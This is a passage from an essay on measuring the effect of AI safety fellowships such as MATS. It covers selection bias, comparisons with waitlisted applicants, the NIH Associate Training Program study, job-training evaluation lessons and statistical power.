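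The ratings can't decide between these possibilities, partly because they exist only for people MATS admitted. A feature that counts heavily in admissions varies less among fellows than among applicants, which makes it look less useful than it was. If r is the correlation between a feature and performance among all applicants, and u is the feature's standard deviation among fellows divided by its standard deviation among applicants, then the correlation among fellows is:

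r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

For example, if a feature has a correlation of 0.5 among applicants, and its spread among fellows is 40% of its spread among applicants, its correlation among fellows would be only 0.23. The share of variation it explains would fall from 25% to 5%.

This may be what happened with a coding test that MATS used. Across three cohorts, the test predicted who got in (AUCs of 0.70 to 0.78) but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. MATS concludes that it should give the test less weight. That may be right, but people who got in despite a poor result must usually have had other strengths, which could hide a real benefit of coding skill. The same caution applies to *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, in which the score for the main track had a correlation of 0.046 with an outside work test. The 87 people who took that work test had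 already got through most of the selection process.

A more basic problem is that mentors' ratings measure how well someone did at MATS, while selection bias depends on what they would have done without it. Years of interest in alignment might not predict the quality of someone's research but still strongly predict whether they would have found a safety job without MATS. To test that, MATS would need to look up the careers of people it rejected, which its published analysis does not do. For now, the best evidence of strong prior motivation among its fellows may be that 30% of alumni said they would have come without a stipend.

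### Sixty early impressions

Evidence from outside MATS suggests that selectors find it hard to tell applicants apart. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, a 2023 essay on LessWrong, includes a senior researcher's early and later ratings of 60 junior safety researchers' promise on a ten-point scale. The average change was only 0.05 points, so the early ratings were neither too harsh nor too generous overall, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points. The two people who turned out strongest had initially seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

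If the changes were independent and roughly followed a bell curve, the difference between two people's changes would have a standard deviation of 1.37 × √2, or 1.94. Someone who started one point behind another person would then have about a 30% chance of ending up ahead, and someone three points behind would have about a 6% chance. Such early ratings would help separate strong applicants from weak ones, but would not help choose between two people near a cut-off.

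The true uncertainty may be greater. The senior researcher made the assessment in retrospect, and people tend to remember their first impressions as closer to their current views than they really were. Both ratings also came from one person, whose standards may differ from other mentors'. Finally, the ratings were of promise as a researcher, and someone who misjudges that badly can still be good at spotting who is determined to work in safety.

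The essay argues that most applications contain too little information for a rejection to mean much. For instance, first-round reviewers for Berkeley's doctoral programme in AI are expected to spend about ten minutes on each application. The essay aims to stop people from giving up too easily, and it mentions a few who abandoned AI safety after rejections from MATS and a similar programme. MATS's figures show that others apply again. A rejected applicant's later career is therefore not quite the same as Y(0), because the rejection itself can change what someone does.

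### The rise before enrolment

Many people begin moving into safety well before they join a programme. Arb Research reports that 8 of the 24 AI Safety Camp participants who answered its survey had already begun the transition and were using the camp to help with it. The essay *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* describes the camp as full of people who had already spent "a year or three" considering alignment. Someone might read about the subject and start a small project in the evenings before looking for a mentor and a stipend.

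If researchers' involvement in safety was already growing before they joined a programme, a before-and-after comparison overstates the programme's effect by including growth that would have happened anyway. In an invented example, a researcher spends 5% of their working time on safety in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 25% in 2024, then joins a fellowship at the start of 2025 and spends 50% of that year on safety. That is a rise of 25 percentage points from 2024, or 45 from 2022. But if their involvement had kept growing by 10 points a year, it would have reached 35% in 2025 without the fellowship, so the fellowship's effect is 15 points.

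Subtracting the earlier trend only partly solves the problem, because trends change. The researcher's safety work might have levelled off at 25% without the fellowship, in which case the whole 25 points would be due to it. Or they might have been about to take a half-time safety job anyway, in which case the fellowship would have had no effect on how much they worked on safety that year. A steady rise before enrolment is consistent with both possibilities.

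Economists found a similar problem when evaluating job training, except that earnings fell before people enrolled. Orley Ashenfelter first described this dip in 1978, and researchers have since found it in many programmes. People often look for training because they have just lost a job or some of their hours. Many people's earnings would soon have recovered anyway, so measuring from the bottom of the dip makes the training look more effective than it was.

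Smith could check this because the Job Training Partnership Act scheme had a randomised trial. People in its control group had applied and been accepted, but were randomly excluded from the training. Their average earnings returned to the level before the dip within six months in all four groups he studied (adult men, adult women, and young people of each sex). Earnings then rose above that level for everyone except adult men. Before-and-after comparisons would have counted the recovery and the later growth as benefits of the scheme.

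Subtracting the change in earnings among eligible people who had not applied did not solve the problem. Most groups of non-applicants had neither the dip nor the later growth, so the estimates still tended to be too high and depended heavily on which months Smith used as "before" and "after". A study comparing safety fellows with machine learning researchers in general could fail in the same way, because most of those researchers were not already becoming more interested in safety.

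*Using the Longitudinal Structure of Earnings* (Ashenfelter and Card, 1985) found three kinds of selection bias in trainees' earnings: permanent, temporary and trend-like. All three probably have counterparts in safety. Some people have worried about technology all their lives, and comparing them with their own past removes this permanent difference. Others were already becoming more involved in safety, so a before-and-after comparison makes a programme look too effective. Temporary enthusiasm makes it look less effective than it is. For example, someone might apply just after reading an alarming book and, without the programme, lose interest within months. If the programme keeps them as involved as they were when they applied, it has had an effect that the comparison would miss. Growing involvement is probably more common among people who get through a long application process, but nobody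 has measured it.

The job training research also suggests checking whether participants had recently changed employment status. *The Pre-Program Earnings Dip and the Determinants of Participation* (Heckman and Smith, 1999) found that recent moves between work, unemployment and being outside the labour force explained who took part in training better than earnings did. It concluded that training often serves as a form of job search. A safety fellowship may do the same for someone who has just finished a doctorate or left a company. That person was about to change their work anyway, so a colleague with the same publication record but a settled job is a poor guide to what they would have done without the fellowship.

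Yearly records can easily miss these changes. In one of Smith's samples, adults eligible for training showed no dip in earnings because the survey had recorded roughly one level of pay for each job. When he averaged each person's earnings over each job in a more detailed survey, the dip disappeared there too. A panel that records one employer and one count of safety papers per researcher each year would similarly hide the rise before a fellowship.

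## Comparing participants with similar people who did not take part

Narrowly rejected applicants probably provide the best evidence of what a programme's participants would have done without it, but no AI safety programme has published a comparison of the two groups. The most complete example of this method comes from medicine, and an AI safety fellowship could copy most of it.

### Physicians who trained at the NIH

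In the 1960s and 1970s, the NIH brought young physicians to its campus in Maryland for two or three years of supervised research, under a scheme called the Associate Training Program. Taking part counted as military service, so many applied at least partly to stay out of Vietnam. Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness (2020), in *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research*, traced 3,075 men who reached the interview stage between 1965 and 1975. Of these, 1,929 attended and 1,146 did not. (Azoulay was also an author of the study of Howard Hughes investigators.)

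The study has a comparison group because an archivist happened to find boxes of index cards on the NIH's unsuccessful interviewees in 2015. Historians had thought these records were gone. The researchers then looked up every career by hand up to 2017, when the youngest of the men was 65, and lost track of only 13 people.

All the men had already passed a paper screening, but those who got in still had stronger records. For instance, 38% belonged to a medical honour society, compared with 26% of the others. They had also applied to more of the NIH's institutes (3.9 on average, against 2.9), which may mean they were keener on research.

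To allow for such differences, Azoulay and colleagues estimated p, each man's chance of attending, from his publications, medical school, intended hospital and other details of his application. They gave each attendee a weight of 1/p and each non-attendee a weight of 1/(1 − p). A non-attendee with an 80% chance of attending counts as five people, because most men like him did attend, while an attendee with the same chance counts as 1.25. After weighting, the two groups have similar records, and the difference in their outcomes estimates the average effect of attending on everyone interviewed. The p/(1 − p) weights from the Howard Hughes study, which estimate the effect on participants, gave similar results.

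| Outcome | Attendees' lead before weighting | Attendees' lead after weighting |
|---|---|---|
| First job after training was in research | 21 percentage points | 17 points |
| Last job was in research | 22 points | 19 points |
| Papers published after training | 92% more | 68% more |

The middle column adjusts for year of graduation and for holding a PhD. In the raw figures, 69% of attendees and 46% of non-attendees started in research. The estimated odds ratio of 2.17 would raise a probability of 46% to about 65%, which makes attendees 1.4 times as likely to start in research. The paper's abstract describes them as twice as likely because it reports the ratio of odds.

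The share of attendees working in research fell from 69% in their first job to 52% in their last, but non-attendees left research too, and the attendees' lead did not narrow. Comparing exit rates only among the men who started in research would be misleading, because the programme had changed who started there.

#### Remaining doubts

Weighting can only remove recorded differences. If interviewers could sense who was already set on a research career, that inclination explains part of the 17-point difference. NBER's *Early Experience with Intensive Research Has Long-Lasting Effects* (2019), a summary of an earlier draft, attributes the final decisions more to the unpredictability of the interviews than to hidden signs of aptitude. Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize, thought he got in because his interviewer wanted a colleague who could talk about books, for example.

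Some firmer evidence suggests that such interviews reveal little. In 1979 the state legislature made the University of Texas Medical School at Houston admit 50 more students, all of whom the school had rejected after interviews, and they did about as well as their classmates. But that result concerns performance in medical school, and an interviewer who cannot predict performance may still notice whether a candidate is mainly interested in laboratory research or in avoiding the army.

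Azoulay and colleagues tried to use the draft lottery, which gave numbers to 1,898 of the men, as a source of random variation in who attended. This didn't work because men whose numbers were called were no more likely to attend. Most had drawn their numbers years before applying and could postpone service while they studied.

They also found that the programme raised later output at least as much among the 1,837 men who had published nothing when they applied. This is mildly reassuring, because interviewers had less evidence for picking out the best of these men. Men who stayed for three years were more likely to start in research than those who stayed for two, but the NIH presumably kept the most promising men for the third year. The comparison group may also include a few men who turned down a place because they preferred to practise medicine, since no record of offers survives.

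Even with these doubts, 17 points is a large effect, and hidden inclination probably does not account for all of it. An AI safety fellowship would be harder to evaluate, because the draft gave physicians with little interest in research a strong reason to apply, whereas hardly anyone applies to a safety fellowship for reasons unrelated to safety or research. The NIH programme also lasted two years or more, so the size of its effect is weak evidence of what a ten-week programme can do.

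### Setting up the comparison for a fellowship

The first step is to choose a comparison group. For the summer 2026 round of MATS, the 63 people on the waiting list would make a good one, because at least one mentor wanted each of them. A wider group would be less similar to the fellows. MATS reports how well its application score predicted which applicants mentors ranked in its main research track. The AUC was 0.82 across all applicants but only 0.68 among finalists, the applicants who reached the mentors (0.5 is no better than chance). Fellows' scores therefore overlap much more with those of finalists than with those of applicants in general.

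The next step is to match or weight the two groups on what was known before the decision. The application score captures much of what selectors saw, but a doctoral student with ten papers on computer vision and a new graduate with none could have the same score and different prospects, so earlier papers matter too. Involvement in safety often rises before people apply, so the records should also cover its recent trend, such as the courses and projects each person took on in each of the previous three years. Stated interest, such as an existing plan for a safety career, is the closest to a direct measure of prior inclination.

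An invented example with only one of these traits shows how the weighting works:

| Plan for a safety career before applying | Fellows | Fellows in safety two years later | Waitlisted | Waitlisted in safety two years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 90 | 63 (70%) | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| No | 30 | 12 (40%) | 30 | 6 (20%) |
| Total | 120 | 75 (62.5%) | 60 | 24 (40%) |

The raw gap is 22.5 points. But three-quarters of the fellows already had a plan, compared with half of the waitlisted. Among people with a plan, p is 90/120, so each waitlisted person gets a weight of 0.75/0.25 = 3. Among the rest, p is 30/60 and the weight is 1. The weighted rate for the waitlisted is then:

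(18 × 3 + 6 × 1) / (30 × 3 + 30 × 1) = 50%

The gap shrinks to 12.5 points, so 10 of the original 22.5 came from differences in earlier plans.

Follow-up for both groups should start on the day of the admissions decision. If it started at the end of the fellowship for fellows, their two-year follow-up would come several months later than that of waitlisted applicants. The accepted group should include everyone who was offered a place, even those who declined or quit. Counting only those who finished would leave out people who declined or quit because safety research did not suit them.

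Repeat applicants can bias the comparison. Azoulay and colleagues kept only each man's latest application, so someone rejected once and admitted later counts only as an attendee. That hardly matters in their study, where under 3% of the men had applied more than once. At MATS, returning applicants made up 46% of those whom mentors ranked, so the same rule would remove many of the most persistent people from the comparison group and make the fellowship look better than it is. Repeat applicants should stay in the group they were in at their first decision.

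#### Comparing each cohort with its own waiting list

With several years of data, the analyst can estimate the gap separately for each year before and after the decision:

y(i, t) = a(i) + λ(c, t) + Σₖ β(c, k) × D(i) × 1[t − c = k] + ε(i, t)

Here y(i, t) is the share of person i's working time spent on safety in year t, and c is the year i's cohort got its decisions. D(i) is 1 for people the programme accepted and 0 for those on the waiting list. The term 1[t − c = k] is 1 when year t falls k years after the decision and 0 otherwise. The sum leaves out k = −1, the reference year. As before, a(i) is a personal baseline and ε(i, t) is what remains unexplained.

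The term λ(c, t) gives each cohort its own year effects, so people accepted in 2024 are compared only with people waitlisted in 2024. If the matching has worked, β(c, k) should be close to zero for the years before the decision. For later years, β(c, k) is the estimated effect on cohort c, k years after the decision. The overall effect after k years is the average of these estimates across cohorts, weighted by the number of fellows in each.

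A simpler regression would pool everyone, with one set of year effects and a single term for having done the fellowship. This can go badly wrong when cohorts start at different times. Suppose that nobody would do any safety work without the fellowship, and that its effect grows with time:

| Share of working time on safety | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows who started in January 2023 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
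| Fellows who started in January 2025 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Between 2024 and 2025 the newer fellows rose by 10 points because of the fellowship. But the older fellows also rose by 10 points, so comparing the two groups gives an effect of zero. If the older fellows had risen by 15 points, the comparison would have given −5. The pooled regression relies partly on comparisons like this, which use people who have already done the fellowship to estimate what would have happened without it. Adding a separate term for each year since the decision helps, but the estimates can still mix cohorts if the fellowship affected them differently.

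In the NIH study, half of the attendees applied between 1965 and 1969, but only 78 of the 1,146 non-attendees did, so a comparison that ignored the dates would mostly be between men from the 1960s and men from the 1970s. Azoulay and colleagues adjusted for graduation year and also reported the periods separately. The effect on entering research was about 17 percentage points for those who applied before 1973 and 13.5 for those who applied from 1973 to 1975. The effect on later publications fell much further, from roughly a doubling to a 15% increase that was not statistically clear. They think the most likely reason is that good research training had become easier to find elsewhere.

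A safety fellowship could change just as fast. According to MATS, summer 2026 was the first round with centralised review, and before that each team of mentors reviewed its own applicants. An estimate of the effect after five years could only use people chosen under the old system.

### Checking matched estimates against randomised ones

The NIH study had no randomised trial to check its answer against, but research on job training did. In the 1970s an American scheme called National Supported Work gave up to a year of supervised work experience to randomly chosen people with very poor job prospects. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde replaced the trial's control group with people from national surveys, to test whether the statistical methods of the day could still reproduce the trial's result.

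Comparisons with men from surveys mostly failed to reproduce the trial's result. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reviews LaLonde's results and the four decades of work that followed. The trial's estimate of the gain in men's 1978 earnings was $886. The survey-based estimates varied widely by method, and many were large and negative. Men in the scheme had earned about $3,000 in 1975, while those in the two main survey groups had earned $14,000 and $19,000. Few of the survey men resembled the participants, so the methods had to extrapolate.

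In 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba used a subset of the men with an extra year of earnings records, discarded survey members unlike the participants, and came close to the trial's answer for that subset, a gain of $1,794. Many economists took this as a sign that matching works. Imbens and Xu reran the analysis with modern methods and found that it depends on the comparison group. With one survey, every method gave a positive effect, and once they had dropped people without close counterparts, the estimates clustered around the trial's figure. With the other survey, dropping such people also brought the methods into closer agreement, but on a negative effect, when the trial had found a gain of $306 for the same kind of men. (Both figures are too imprecise to rule out that they agree.)

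So several methods can agree and still be wrong. To look for hidden differences, Imbens and Xu ran a placebo test, which applies the same method to an outcome the programme cannot have affected. They used earnings in 1975, before the training began. A sound comparison should show no effect, but with either survey every method showed a large negative one. Even where matching had reproduced the trial's result, the test did not support the assumption behind matching, and a researcher without the trial could not have known that the answer was close.

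LaLonde's survey members had never applied for the training, so part of his problem would not arise in a comparison with near-miss applicants. His results are a stronger reason not to compare fellows with machine learning researchers in general. The placebo test is still just as useful for a fellowship. An evaluator could match on everything up to two years before the decision, then compare how much safety work the two groups did in the final year before it. If the future fellows were already doing more, the matching has missed a difference between the groups. Published papers would be a poor measure for this test, because most applicants have none on safety, but course records and dated side projects could work.

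A long history makes the test more convincing. Imbens and Xu point to a study of Massachusetts lottery players that had six years of earnings data from before each win and passed its placebo tests easily. Few applicants to a safety fellowship have a comparable six-year record.

### How strong a hidden inclination would have to be

An evaluator can't measure a hidden trait but can work out how strong it would need to be to explain the result. In the simplest case, some applicants have a strong inclination towards safety that no record shows, and the bias is:

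bias = (extra share of strongly inclined people among fellows) × (extra chance of safety work that the inclination brings)

To wipe out the 12.5 points in the invented example, the two factors must multiply to 12.5 points:

| Extra chance of safety work for strongly inclined people | Extra share of them needed among fellows |
|---|---|
| 25 points | 50 points |
| 50 points | 25 points |
| 75 points | 17 points |

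These numbers are easier to judge when compared with those for a measured trait. In the example, a prior plan for a safety career was 25 points more common among fellows and raised the chance of safety work by 40 points among the waitlisted, which accounts for the 10 points that weighting removed. A hidden trait would have to matter slightly more than that, among people who gave the same answer about their plans. This is demanding but possible when mentors can interview applicants and ask what they would do if they didn't get in.

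The same reasoning applies to the NIH programme. Weighting cut the gap in first research jobs from 21.2 to 16.8 points, so the measured traits accounted for 4.4 points. Hidden traits would have to account for nearly four times as much to remove the rest. Azoulay and colleagues used the economist Emily Oster's more refined version, which also factors in how much of the variation in outcomes the measured traits explain. For each research outcome they tested, hidden traits would have to be far more closely tied to selection than the measured ones were to remove the gap.

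That refinement matters a lot for safety fellowships. If application forms contain little useful information, adjusting for them will barely change the estimate. The simple calculation will then make the result look very secure, even though the estimate barely changed only because the forms were uninformative. Asking applicants better questions about their plans would improve the evaluation more than any later statistical correction.

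### How many applicants it would take

Chance is a more immediate problem than hidden inclination. With 120 fellows and 60 people on the waiting list, the 12.5 points in the example could easily be anything from about −4 to 29. The smallest true gap that a study has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly:

2.8 × √(b(1 − b) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here b is the share of people who end up in safety, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. (The 2.8 is 1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80% chance.) For a cohort like the summer 2026 one, with about 120 people accepted and 63 waitlisted, and half of them in safety later on:

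2.8 × √(0.25 × (1/120 + 1/63)) = 0.218

So only a gap of about 22 points would show up reliably. Pooling cohorts of the same size helps slowly, because the detectable gap shrinks with the square root of their number:

| Cohorts pooled | Smallest gap with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22 points |
| 2 | 15 points |
| 5 | 10 points |
| 10 | 7 points |

If a fellowship had an effect as large as the NIH programme's 17 points, a study of one cohort would fail to detect it about two times in five. If the effect were 10 points, the study would fail to detect it three times in four. The actual chances of missing the effect are slightly higher, because weighting reduces the effective size of the comparison group. In the invented example, 60 waitlisted people with weights of 3 and 1 give about as much precision as 48 people with equal weights.

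The main limit is the waiting list, which has only 63 people. With a comparison group that small, the smallest detectable gap would stay above 17 points however many fellows there were. Adding the other finalists, whom no mentor ranked, would bring the group to 678 and lower the smallest detectable gap to 14 points. But the comparison would be less fair, because mentors had considered those finalists and passed them over.

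MATS had taken 446 fellows by the time it advertised the summer 2026 round. If earlier rounds left near misses in the same proportion, MATS could already detect a gap of about 11 percentage points from its records, though some of those fellows finished too recently to have a two-year outcome. Smaller programmes would have to pool their data. *Integrating clinical and research training in child psychiatry* (Calhoun, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) compared 30 trainees with 60 people whom the programme had ranked similarly but who trained elsewhere. The programme needed fifteen yearly cohorts to reach 30 trainees. For an outcome that half of them reach, a study of that size can reliably detect only a gap of about 31 points or more.

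### When rejected applicants train elsewhere

Everyone in that psychiatry comparison group got some other training, and so did many unsuccessful NIH applicants. Over their careers, NIH attendees spent only about six months longer in training than unsuccessful applicants, though the programme took at least two years. The NIH estimate is therefore the effect of training there instead of somewhere else, and it would probably be larger if the comparison group had received no research training.

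Rejected applicants to safety fellowships also have plenty of alternatives, and rejection letters often recommend some of them. Suppose a fellowship raises the chance of working in safety by 20 points, and 40% of the waitlisted join another one that works equally well. The expected gap is then:

20 × (1 − 0.4) = 12 points

Those people are likely to be the most determined, so dropping them from the comparison group would make the fellowship look more effective than it is. Dividing the 12 points by 0.6 would recover the 20, but only if the other fellowships are equally good. A funder deciding whether to close one fellowship while the others continue needs the 12-point figure, while a funder deciding whether fellowships in general are worth funding needs something closer to 20.

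### Jobs that someone else would have filled

Fellows and waitlisted applicants may also compete for the same jobs. If there were 100 people in each group and 100 safety jobs between them, 50 from each group might get one without the fellowship. If the fellowship then gave its participants better references, 60 fellows and 40 waitlisted applicants might get jobs instead. The comparison would show a gap of 20 percentage points, but only 10 of those would be the fellows' gain. The other 10 would be the waitlisted applicants' loss, and the number of people working in safety would be unchanged.

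Following individuals can't fix this, because a fellow's record doesn't show who came second for the job. One proposal, from the 2026 audit of safety talent programmes, is to ask hiring managers, when they hire someone, who else was a finalist and what they would have done if this candidate had not applied. If they would have hired someone nearly as good, the gain is only the difference between the two candidates, whereas if they would have left the post empty, it is close to the whole value of the work.

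The fellowship can still be useful even if the runner-up for a job was equally good. One commenter on the audit pointed out that programmes save employers from having to search for and screen candidates, which helps when few people have time to hire. The number of jobs also isn't fixed. About 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded start-ups in the field, and these may employ people who were runners-up for other jobs.

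### A few exceptional fellows

Comparing participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place mostly measures what a programme does for people close to the borderline. Someone who had worked on admissions at ML4Good objected that this misses the point of running a programme. They expect the best three participants on a 15-place course to have more impact than the other 12 combined, and a comparison with rejected applicants would never include anyone like those three.

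The audit's author replied that such people are also the most likely to enter safety without help, so the programme may make the least difference to the participants who achieve the most. Results for applicants near the borderline are also the right evidence for a funder deciding whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60.

The NIH data offer some support for this reply. By the end of their careers, 7.7% of attendees and 2.2% of non-attendees had joined a scientific elite, which Azoulay and colleagues defined by honours such as a Nobel Prize or membership of a national academy. The odds ratio was 3.7. Weighting for selection and for early exit from research reduced it to 1.77, a much larger proportional fall than for first jobs in research. Much of the attendees' advantage in joining this elite therefore seems to come from differences that existed before they attended, though an odds ratio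 of 1.77 would still be a valuable effect.

We can learn little about the rarest successes with any method. Seven attendees and no non-attendees won a Nobel Prize, but if the seven prizes had fallen at random among the 3,075 men, there would still be a 4% chance that attendees won them all. Matching also can't reliably identify which participants gained most. When Imbens and Xu estimated the effect of job training for each kind of participant, the estimates from the randomised data ranged from −$236 to $3,817. One of the survey comparisons got the average nearly right, but its estimates ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102.

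### The argument over doing it

The audit set off a long exchange between evaluators and people who run programmes. Its author argued that a retrospective comparison would cost little, because programmes already have their applicants' scores, and most people's jobs and publications are public. Another commenter suggested paying rejected applicants $50 each to say what they are doing now. For the 63 people on MATS's waiting list, that would be $3,150, less than one month's stipend for one fellow. The analysis would cost more than that, and Ryan Kidd of MATS said people who understand both evaluation and AI safety are hard to hire. One sceptic thought these programmes obviously work, and would rather spend the money on a good manager who improves the programme.

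Drawing lots among strong applicants, or comparing people just above and just below a score cut-off, could give better evidence. Kidd objected mainly to drawing lots. Mentors at MATS are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and the best mentors want only the strongest applicants. MATS can't make them accept anyone else and would risk losing them if it tried. He also thinks that one weaker cohort could do lasting harm because human-level AI may be only a few years away, and that the most valuable results of a fellowship take six to 18 months to appear.

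These are serious objections to an experiment, but they barely apply to a study of past cohorts, as the audit's author pointed out. Such a study wouldn't require anyone to accept a different fellow, and people who applied in 2023 or 2024 could be studied without further waiting. Urgency is arguably a reason to look at those records now, since MATS could use the results to choose its next cohorts.

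Consent is a harder problem, because applicants gave programmes their details for selection, not for a study of their careers. The audit's author proposes either asking past applicants for permission or documenting a legal case for using the data without it, and removing names before the analysis in both cases. New application forms could include a tick-box for consent. Asking past applicants could distort the result, because rejected applicants who are still in safety are probably more willing to help than those who gave up. The comparison group would then look too successful, and the fellowship less effective than it is.

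A programme could also run the study privately and publish it only if the result was favourable. Commenters recommended that programmes publicly register their outcomes and methods before anyone sees the data, and that someone who does not know which applicants were admitted decide who counts as working in safety. A staff member at the Centre for Effective Altruism worried that a study too small to detect a realistic effect would lead people to conclude that a programme does nothing. Publishing the range of plausible effects would make that mistake less likely. If one MATS cohort showed no gap, the range would still run from about −15 to 15 points.
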